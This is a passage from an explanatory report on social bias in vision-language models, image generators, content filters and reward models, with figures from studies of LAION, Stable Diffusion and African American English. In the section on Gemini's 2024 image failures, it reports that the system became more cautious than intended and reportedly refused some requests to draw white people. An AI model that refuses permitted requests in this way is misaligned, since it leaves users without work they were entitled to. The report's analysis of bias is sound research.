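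The model had to choose from eight captions, seven of them offensive, and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the test doesn't show that a product built on ViT-L-14 would call three in four Black men criminals. Small differences can also decide the result. The test converts cosines into probabilities by multiplying them by 100 and exponentiating, so a cosine of 0.27 for "criminal" and 0.25 for "human being" gives odds of *e*² to 1, or about 7 to 1. Birhane and colleagues call the models brittle and say that a synonym for "human being" or another sentence template could reverse the results. They also found in preliminary work that the "criminal" label correlated strongly with measurements such as the width of the face relative to its height, which recalls the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Their point is that they used the standard settings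 and still found it hard to avoid the harm. That seems a fair warning about these models, but the test is weak evidence for a general law about size.

The ape labels, which have a long history as racist abuse, almost never came first in any of the models. In a related test, *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of filtering web data, found that its best models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of faces in any group. The paper concludes that careful data selection is important. But the LAION models also scored close to zero on these labels, so better selection alone can't explain the low figure.

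### Size or composition

The two LAION sets differ in how they were filtered as well as in size. For the 400-million set, LAION kept image-text pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, a threshold it chose after looking at examples and called conservative. It lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger set. Birhane and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the extra hateful captions in the larger set: the lower threshold and heavier use of low-quality parts of the web. Their data can't separate these explanations from an effect of size.

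Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, argue that the source of training data matters more than the amount. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with models trained on LAION and measured skew as the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. On a balanced set of portraits, the large CLIP model had a gender skew of 0.23 for crime labels, while the LAION model of the same size, trained on the same number of pairs, had a skew of 2.18. For race, CLIP had the larger skew, at 5.28 compared with 2.76 for the LAION model. The paper's abstract describes these directions the wrong way round, and the smaller models show a different pattern, but the figures support the claim that two collections of equal size can produce very different biases.

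In Al Sahili and colleagues' table of results, skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons and fell in the other 10 when LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. They nevertheless write that every measure of bias got worse.

Ghate and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the training data predicted a model's bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on two tasks in which a misleading clue can cause errors. The models had to recognise blond hair, which is rarer in men, and tell city cars from country cars placed against the wrong background. Each model was scored by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. On the car task, models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on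 an unfiltered collection of similar size.

Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing this 25-point gap to filtering alone, because the two averages also cover different model designs. Another curated collection, of 2.5 billion pairs, did worse than the unfiltered one, at 49.7%. They also found that models trained on more data tended to do better for the worst-off group, the opposite of what Birhane and colleagues feared. But recognising a truck in a city street has little to do with racist captions, so a collection could improve recognition and still do harm through its captions.

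Some evidence suggests that dataset size matters in its own right. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines 43 CLIP models for prejudices about things that a face can't reveal, such as whether someone is trustworthy or gay. Human-like judgements of this kind appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset. A plausible explanation for the combined results is that the composition of the data determines which associations a model can learn, while a larger dataset lets it pick up fainter ones. Testing this properly would require enlarging a dataset without changing its sources or filter, and training several model designs on each version.

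### Who appears in the photographs

Until recently, researchers knew little about who appears in LAION's photographs, because the collection has no labels for race or gender. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the roughly 376 million images they could still obtain. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. After dropping boxes too small to judge reliably, they had 199,931,986 left, in 107.5 million images.

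There were too many people to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers to do it. For race, they collected images whose captions contained words connected with one of seven groups, such as the names of countries. Three existing AI models labelled a sample of 7 million images, and the team kept those where all three labels matched the caption. They trained and tested a classifier on 25,000 images per group, plus 25,000 unclear ones, and used it to label the full set. They did much the same for gender, but without the caption words. The labels record how a model classified a person's appearance, and the gender labels allow only for men and women.

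To check the result, two people labelled 648 images. The usual measure of agreement between raters is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, the two people reached 0.654. If the eight labels were equally common, this would mean that they agreed on about 70% of the images. The classifier's average agreement with them was 0.638, almost as high, so its main weakness is one that people share. Much of the disagreement concerned who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

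Men made up about 42% of the labelled boxes and women 35%. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign a race for more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. For each group they calculated

Δ = (share of the group among the crime-word images / its share in the whole dataset) − 1,

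leaving out images in which race or gender was unclear or mixed. A group with 4% of the dataset and 12% of the crime-word images would have a Δ of +200%.

| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These figures measure how often a group and a word occur together, which is what a model like CLIP learns from. They don't show that the captions accuse the person pictured, who may be a victim, a judge or an actor in a crime drama. They also don't show whether the press covers crime by some groups more than by others, because the team had no measure of actual crime to compare with. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% were negative for men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people, the highest share for any group.

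The Middle Eastern figure is the most striking, but also one of the most vulnerable to labelling errors. Human raters often disagreed about this group, and the classifier learned to identify it from photographs accompanied by the names of particular countries. If many of those were news pictures of wars, the classifier may have learned to treat uniforms or weapons as signs that a person is Middle Eastern, which would inflate the link with crime words. The team noticed that its gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. However, such an error would have to be very large to explain a tripling, and the team reports that its findings held when it accepted only the classifier's more confident race labels.

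### From the photographs to the models

Girrbach and colleagues used these labels to check whether skews in the data reappear in models. They took about 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they selected the images that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women rather than men, using nearly the same formula that Caliskan and colleagues used for word lists. They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion generate pictures for each word, stopping at 100 usable pictures or 500 in total, and calculated the share that showed women.

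Plotting the data's skew against the model's skew gives a cloud of points, one for each word, through which one can draw the best-fitting straight line. R-squared measures how well the line predicts the model:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

Here *y* is the model's skew for a word, *ŷ* is the line's prediction and *ȳ* is the average over all words. If guessing the average for every word gives a total squared error of 100 and the line reduces this to 36, R² is 0.64. On the main word list, R² was 0.64 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for the other. For a typical CLIP model it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used to test it. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from how often words and genders occur together. R² was lower on a second list, which had more adjectives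 and other general words.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with employment statistics, because it uses the data from which the CLIP models learned. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the team expected to be similar. But the result doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of the bias and the model caused the rest. Like the correlation between the word embedding and employment figures, R² would be just as high if the model had doubled every skew, so it can't rule out that the model exaggerated the skews in the data.

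The unexplained part probably has several sources. A word can acquire a gender indirectly, as "nurse" did in the word embeddings through neighbours such as "receptionist", and a count of direct co-occurrences misses this. The relationship may also be curved, although fitting curves instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points. Training choices and exaggeration by the model could also contribute. Some of the unexplained part must be noise from wrong labels and from estimating a share with 100 pictures. Researchers would have to retrain models on altered data to find out how much each source contributes, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do.

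They tried to trace racial bias in the same way, but the results were inconclusive because too few images combined one of the words with a person who was not white. A word that appears with 100 people may appear with only a handful from a small group, and a share calculated from so few is mostly chance. There is therefore good evidence of a link from data to model for gender, but the racial skew with crime words has been shown only in the photographs. The Chicago faces can't fill this gap for the group with the largest skew, because people in that database could describe themselves only as Asian, Black, Latin or white.

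## Image generators: when a model exaggerates its data

Girrbach and colleagues could predict much of Stable Diffusion's gender skew from LAION's captions, but their method can't distinguish a generator that copies a skew from one that enlarges it. To do that, researchers have to directly compare a percentage from the pictures a model makes with one from a baseline.

### Why guessing the majority pays

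Suppose 66% of the cooking pictures in a training set show women, and a program has to label the cook as a woman or a man in pictures too blurred to tell. If it always answers "woman", it is right 66% of the time. If it matches the data by answering "woman" at random in 66% of cases, it is right only about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). Training for accuracy therefore rewards answers that are more skewed than the data. Most real pictures contain other clues, so the exaggeration comes mainly from pictures where those clues are weak.

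The cooking figure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, an early study of bias amplification in programs that label pictures. They used about 60,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 212 activities and with the person performing it. For each activity, they calculated

*b* = pictures with a woman / (pictures with a woman + pictures with a man),

and did the same for men. Amplification is *b* in the program's labels for new pictures minus *b* in the training set, for whichever gender had the majority in training. For cooking, *b* rose from 0.66 to 0.84, an amplification of 18 points.

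Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification over all activities was 5 points, and only 46% of activities showed any. Where one gender already had more than 70% of the training pictures, the average was 7.2 points. Zhao and colleagues then forced the program to keep each activity's gender ratio, across the whole test set, within 5 points of the training ratio. This removed about 40% of the average amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. The training ratio was still the target, so even a perfect repair would have labeled the cook as a woman in two-thirds of the cooking pictures.

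### Captions that mention the exception

There is less reason to expect an image generator to exaggerate. It isn't scored on picking the single most likely answer, and its training pushes it to produce pictures in roughly the proportions of the data. Early audits still found very large skews.

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion make 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with a real US figure of 56%. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. Some results departed from the workforce statistics without exaggerating a real majority. In the US workforce, white people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs, but the generator made most cooks non-white and most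 chefs white, which fits the prestige of the two jobs better than it fits the statistics.

The race figures are rough, because the team used CLIP, itself a component of Stable Diffusion, to sort every face into white, Black or Asian by its similarity to average portraits. A comparison with the US workforce also can't show whether the generator exaggerated its training data or copied it, and the same limit applies to the workers invented by language models.

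Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with LAION itself. For 62 occupations, they made 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and looked up 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. With *G* as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* as the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is

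*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below 50%, so *A* is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average *A* across all occupations was 12.6 points.

Captions explain much of the difference between the training pictures and the generated ones. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". In LAION, captions gave the person's gender for 68% of pictures of female mechanics and 30% of pictures of male mechanics. Researchers' prompts leave gender out, so the fair comparison is with pictures whose captions also leave it out. Among those, women made up only 10% of engineers, the same share as in the generated pictures.

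Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were closer to the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 points |
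| Training captions used as prompts | 0.7 points |

This is good evidence that the generator mostly reproduced what it had learned from similar captions. Users who type short prompts still get one woman among ten engineers, although a quarter of the engineers in the training collection are women. The distinction matters more to developers, who might reduce the skew by rewriting captions so that they mention gender equally often for everyone. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, cites the fall from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, although the original paper used those figures to argue that no amplification had occurred.

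The method excludes every occupation in which the majority changes from women to men or the reverse. If a generator turned mostly female occupations into mostly male ones, the average would omit its worst cases.

### Training data, the workforce or an even split

Companies rarely disclose the training data of commercial generators, so most audits compare the pictures with labour statistics or with an even split between men and women. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used both. The test had 75 prompts: 25 for jobs that men dominate, 25 for jobs that women dominate and 25 for mixed jobs. Each model made one picture per prompt, in July and August 2025. If *p* is the share of men and *d* = *p* − 0.5 is its distance from an even split, the change in skew is

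(*d* in the pictures / *d* in the workforce − 1) × 100%,

averaged over the male-dominated and the female-dominated jobs.

| | Men in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Men in all jobs | Change in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 49% | – |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 47% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 16% | 67% | +26% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88% | 24% | 57% | +1% |
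| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 38% | 49% | −59% |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas both look balanced if one counts only the total number of men and women. But Gen-4 almost always assigned jobs by gender, while Nova Canvas mixed the genders far more than the American labour market does. Developers would consider Nova Canvas inaccurate if they wanted to match the workforce, but the best of the thirteen models if they wanted an even split.

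Imagen 4 Fast showed too many men in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. This exaggerated the skew of male-dominated jobs by about 22% and reduced that of female-dominated jobs by about 21%. The two effects nearly cancel out in the average score, so the model appears to mirror the workforce. That score changes sign, to −2%, if global labour figures replace the American ones.

The thirteen models together did the same. Men made up 93% of the pictures for male-dominated jobs, 12 points more than in the workforce. For female-dominated jobs, the paper reports men in 22.5% of the pictures and 17% of the jobs, which means the models understated women's majority, although Contreras writes that they exaggerated it. Results for individual models call for some caution, since a single picture moves them by 4 points. Four language models looked up the labour statistics, and Contreras's company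 makes the testing software.

The excess of men was much larger in older open models. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and classified 76% as men. Even for ten occupations with a history of female majorities, 58% were men. Women make up 82% of American social workers but only 22% of those drawn by version 2.1. Gupta and Brown count this as amplification, which seems the wrong word when a female majority has become a male one. The formula from the LAION comparison excludes such cases. If it didn't, it would show a small reduction in bias here (28 − 32 = −4 points), because the pictures are 28 points from an even split and the workforce is 32. It would be more accurate to say that these models draw a man unless the prompt strongly suggests a woman.

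A program called DeepFace assigned the genders, using a setting that made it label every picture, even if it found no face. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with the program on 48, so mislabeling is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Labour statistics used as a baseline also describe only one country and one period, so the same picture of a job can exaggerate reality in one country and understate it in another. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), for example, compared five generators with figures from the German Federal Employment Agency.

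### Guidance

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise, like the static on an old television, and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. At each step, a network estimates which change would make the picture more plausible. This process alone often produces pictures that only loosely fit the prompt, so developers add a technique called classifier-free guidance.

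With guidance, the network makes two estimates at every step, one for the user's prompt and one for an empty prompt. The difference between them represents what the prompt contributes, and the program multiplies that difference. In the notation of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair!*, the guided estimate is

*s*(*x*, ∅) + *w* [*s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, ∅)],

where *x* is the unfinished picture, *y* the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and *w* the guidance scale. At *w* = 1 the empty prompt cancels out and there is no extra guidance. Typical default settings run from 4 to 7.5, and many programs let the user change them.

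Multiplying what is typical of a prompt also multiplies its stereotypes. In a simplified case in which all pictures of women respond alike to the prompt, and so do all pictures of men, the odds of getting a woman are

odds(*w*) = odds(∅) × [odds(*y*) / odds(∅)]^*w*.

Take a job for which the unguided model draws 40% women. The result of guidance depends on how many women the model draws for an empty prompt:

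| Guidance scale | If the empty prompt gives 50% women | If the empty prompt gives 60% women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 12% |

Real generators respond in the same direction but less sharply than this, because pictures of women differ greatly from one another. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The model's pictures were less skewed than its data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed with strong guidance.

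When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype also varied with the number of denoising steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. As steps were added, picture quality stopped improving early, but the skew kept rising. Roos and colleagues suggest that the errors caused by taking few steps push some pictures towards rarer outcomes. They did not measure the skew in LAION's pictures of lawyers, so the lawyer test can't show which settings exaggerated the data and which understated it.

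Guidance may also explain why generators draw too many men. Kim and colleagues measured the share of women for 25 occupations at low and high guidance in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Their results imply that both models draw more women than men when the prompt is empty. Stronger guidance lowers the share of women in a job unless that share is already higher than the empty prompt's (see the right-hand column of the table). The threshold was 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, so a job with a modest female majority loses women as guidance increases. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance enlarged the real majority in 96% of tests on male-dominated jobs but in only 40% of tests on female-dominated ones. The difference was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75% and 71%.

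Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the empty prompt so that it leaned less towards women, and most of the imbalance between male and female jobs shrank. In FLUX.2, a version of this change cut the average variation in the share of women across guidance scales from 16 points to 8. At the worst scale, the average job was still 36 points from an even split, down from 44. Guidance does cause exaggeration, but most of the distance from an even split was there without it.

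The programs in the LAION comparison also used guidance, yet amplification nearly vanished when the prompts were real training captions. The two findings are probably compatible. Unlike a five-word prompt that leaves the person's gender open, a caption that mentions a beard or a dress already indicates it, so guidance has little to exaggerate.

### Correcting too much

Developers can also add safeguards that act between the prompt and the picture, as OpenAI had done with its generator DALL·E by 2022. Bianchi and colleagues found that with these in place, DALL·E's pictures of occupations had a range of skin tones, but that stereotypes persisted elsewhere. For example, a request for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a woman who appeared to be listening to someone else.

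Google's Gemini showed the opposite failure in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers or for popes gave similar results. Some users also said Gemini refused to draw white people when asked. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than intended. Google began to restore the feature that August, with a new image model.

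Google applied the same baseline to requests for a generic figure, such as "a doctor", and requests for a known historical group. A varied set of faces is a reasonable answer to the first kind of request, for which no particular person is correct, but not to the second. This narrower explanation fits the facts better than the common claim that the episode proves correcting bias distorts the truth.

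Newer image generators have defaults that are just as lopsided, but the skew differs between companies. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two generators for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. The OpenAI results depended heavily on the wording, with men in 99% of the pictures of "a human being" and women in 72% of the pictures of "someone". DeepFace classified about 96% of the people from both generators as white.

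Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier tendency to show too many men. The system's workings are secret, so this is a guess. The race results count against a general policy of diversity, since none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images was classified as Black. The images also came through the API, which may handle prompts differently from the consumer app.

### What the pictures do to viewers

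A skewed picture is a representational harm in itself. Experiments have partly answered whether it also changes how people treat each other.

For *Online Images Amplify Gender Bias*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues examined over a million pictures from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Gender associations were stronger in the pictures than in online text about the same occupations and social roles. In an experiment with 450 people, those who searched Google for pictures of occupations had more gendered beliefs about them afterwards than those who searched for written descriptions. These were ordinary web pictures, so the experiment is relevant to the training data as well as to the generators trained on it.

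In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested whether generated pictures affect people's judgements. White men appeared in 85% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, far above their share of the job in the United States. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from a row of faces. They chose a white man about 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and about 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. This is a clear effect of a brief exposure, but the choice had no consequences for anyone, and the test came soon after the pictures.

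A hiring experiment comes closer to a real decision. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer-service job. Everyone saw the same twelve applicants with ordinary photographs, mixed in with eight others. For one group, those eight had generated faces, chosen because earlier raters had found them very attractive. For another, they had real faces. People who saw the generated faces would have invited 72.5% of the twelve ordinary applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw real faces. They also rated the twelve as slightly less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

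In this experiment the generated faces harmed real applicants overall, but the published comparison does not show whether applicants of some races were harmed more than others. In the same paper, programs trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness scored 51,300 faces from 27 generators. White faces scored higher than Black ones in every generator on both main measures, which is a reason to look for such a difference. On one measure the gap was 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in photographs of real people, so prejudice in the scoring program can't easily explain all of it. The photographs came from research collections, not the generators' training data, so the comparison shows exaggeration only relative to that sample of real faces. The effect on interviews might be weaker with typical generated faces, since Alvero and colleagues deliberately used the most attractive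 ones.

### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures end up on the web, where developers collect the next training set. This creates a feedback loop like the one that can arise when police records guide later patrols. Whether the bias keeps growing depends on how much each model exaggerates the patterns in its data and how much new human-made material each training set includes.

Suppose that women make up 30% of the engineers in pictures made by people, and that every model draws a share of women 5 percentage points lower than the share in its training data. The first model learns only from the human pictures and draws 25%. Each later model learns from an equal mixture of human pictures and the previous model's output. The second model's data therefore contains 27.5% women, and it draws 22.5%. The third draws 21.25%, and the share eventually settles at 20%, which doubles the original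 error to 10 points. If only a tenth of each new training set comes from people, the share eventually falls to zero. Models that reproduced their data exactly would stay at 30% with either mixture.

In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto tested such loops in image classification, labelling who does what in a picture, and text generation. Bias stayed more stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. It grew more when the model favoured the most likely answer, as in the blurred cooking pictures. Strong guidance should carry the same risk because it also makes typical results more common.

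Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed successive models in *Fairness Feedback Loops* and found that minority groups could lose representation even when the first dataset was balanced. Small random losses can build up because a later model can't learn from people who are no longer in its data. In their simulations, choosing each batch of training examples so that it represented the groups properly reduced the damage.

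These simulations follow a fixed procedure, whereas companies change their data, filters and training methods with every release. The four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested drew men in 77%, 77%, 81% and 70% of pictures, whereas a simple loop would produce a steady rise. Their test doesn't rule out a loop, though, because it did not establish how many generated pictures each version was trained on.

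## African American English: filtered out, marked as toxic and judged

Image generators often learn about a group from pictures that outsiders took and captioned. Language models can also learn from the group's own writing, but only if that writing reaches the training data. Researchers have studied how African American English is treated at nearly every stage of making a language model, from the collection of web pages to the judgements that finished models make about the dialect's speakers.

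Linguists regard African American English as a variety of English with consistent rules, not as mainstream English with mistakes. "He be driving" means he drives regularly. "He at home" leaves out the "is" that mainstream English requires. A second negative reinforces the first instead of cancelling it, so the song lyric "None of my cars ain't rented" means none of them is rented. According to *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), about 80% of African Americans speak the dialect, or roughly one American in ten. Some people of other backgrounds speak it too, and many speakers switch to mainstream English at work or at school.

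### Removed before training

Google researchers assembled C4, a collection of 365 million web pages, to train a language model called T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a blocklist. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive searches, and it included "sex" as well as slurs.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted the pages by dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places people posted them from. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it linked to Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those it linked to white speakers. Many of the removed pages were harmless. When the team grouped a sample of 100,000 by topic, only 31% fell into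 mainly sexual groups, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

The blocklist still explains only a small part of the dialect's scarcity. Deas and colleagues used the same program to count pages in the dialect and found that they made up 0.07% of C4 with the blocklist and 0.11% without it. Across the main collections they studied, which developers use or intend for training language models, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. Comparing these figures with the 10% of Americans who speak the dialect exaggerates the shortfall, because people who speak a dialect at home usually write web pages in mainstream English.

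Developers also use programs that score each page for quality, often by its resemblance to reference texts such as Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested one such filter on school newspapers. The filter favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

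That count is weak evidence. For this test, the team chose texts that the tweet-based program gave at least an 80% probability of being in the dialect. But when three native speakers with training in linguistics checked pages from C4 that had scored this high, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the flagged pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, and a good quality filter should remove lists of search terms. The 42% figure is also weak evidence, because a reclaimed form of the N-word, common in friendly conversation among Black Americans, is both a marker of the dialect and an entry on the blocklist. This made a high removal rate almost inevitable.

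Much of the African American English that remains in the data is distorted. The native speakers who reviewed C4 texts thought that 51% of those in which they found features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the C4 pages flagged as dialect shared passages with hip hop lyrics. The reviewers also marked about a quarter of the texts as stereotyping, but their agreement on this was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.02), so that figure is unreliable.

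Loosening the filters would not add much everyday speech to the training data. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Developers would have to collect them, and Deas and colleagues warn that doing so without the speakers' consent could invade their privacy.

Models have learned to write African American English even though it is scarce in their training data. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to rate text from three models that had received a few examples in the prompt. The raters found it about as authentic as transcripts of real Black speakers, and not mocking. A model can therefore know the dialect's grammar well and still associate the dialect with bad things.

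### Marked as offensive

Social media companies find hateful and abusive posts using programs that learn from posts people have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000.

The more strongly a tweet's wording suggested African American English, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second). In the first collection, the dialect was barely correlated with the label "hate speech". The workers seem to have read the dialect's vocabulary as rude more than hateful.

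Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of its training data. The false positive rates below are the shares of tweets with some other label that the classifier wrongly labeled offensive or abusive.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate for "offensive", first collection | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Overall accuracy, first collection | 94.3% | 87.5% |
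| False positive rate for "abusive", second collection | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy, second collection | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on the dialect than on white-aligned English, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that workers had not called offensive. This was possible because the collection contained few such tweets. The classifier made mistakes on only 5.7% of all dialect tweets, so at most about 12% of them (0.057 / 0.463) were inoffensive by the workers' labels. The people who built the collection had found tweets by starting from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database, so they were more likely to include dialect tweets with reclaimed slurs than dialect tweets about everyday subjects.

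The false positives also show that the classifier amplified the workers' bias. The workers had judged these tweets not offensive, but the classifier labeled 46% of them offensive. It gains accuracy by choosing the most common label, like a program that labels every blurred cook a woman.

The skew also appeared in ordinary tweets. In a separate collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave dialect tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For authors who had stated their race in a survey, the figures were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This gap is probably smaller because many Black authors don't tweet in the dialect. Sap and colleagues assumed, but could not check, that neither group's tweets were really ruder on average.

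A tool that makes such errors can silence the people it should protect. Hate speech mostly targets minorities, so a company might install a filter partly to protect its Black users. If the company deleted everything that the first classifier flagged, harmless tweets in the dialect would be five times as likely to disappear as other harmless tweets. The filter would delete a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur but might keep a racist post in polite mainstream English. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the second as equally harmless. Sap and colleagues did not measure how many posts any company removed, so the number of people silenced is unknown.

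In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets. Davidson and Weber had helped build the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues criticised. The two studies agree, so the problem is unlikely to have come from one careless group of labellers.

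Better instructions can reduce the bias in the labels. Sap and colleagues had new workers judge 1,351 tweets. With no extra information, the workers said 42.5% of the dialect tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't show whether the rates fell for that reason or because the workers understood the tweets better.

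### Scored by reward models

Human judgement enters again during post-training, when people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model misjudges answers in a dialect, this training passes the error on to the language model.

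In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American English using rules that changed grammar and spelling. All 17 models chose the better answer less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

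All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers translated into African American English. But when both texts in a pair were written by people, nine models gave higher scores to the dialect, six to mainstream English, and two showed no clear preference. The reward models may partly have been marking down clumsy translation. In an earlier test, speakers gave text produced by the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt attached, which is not what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues call for a test with prompts and answers written by speakers of the dialect, which would show whether the models mark down the dialect itself or only clumsy translation.

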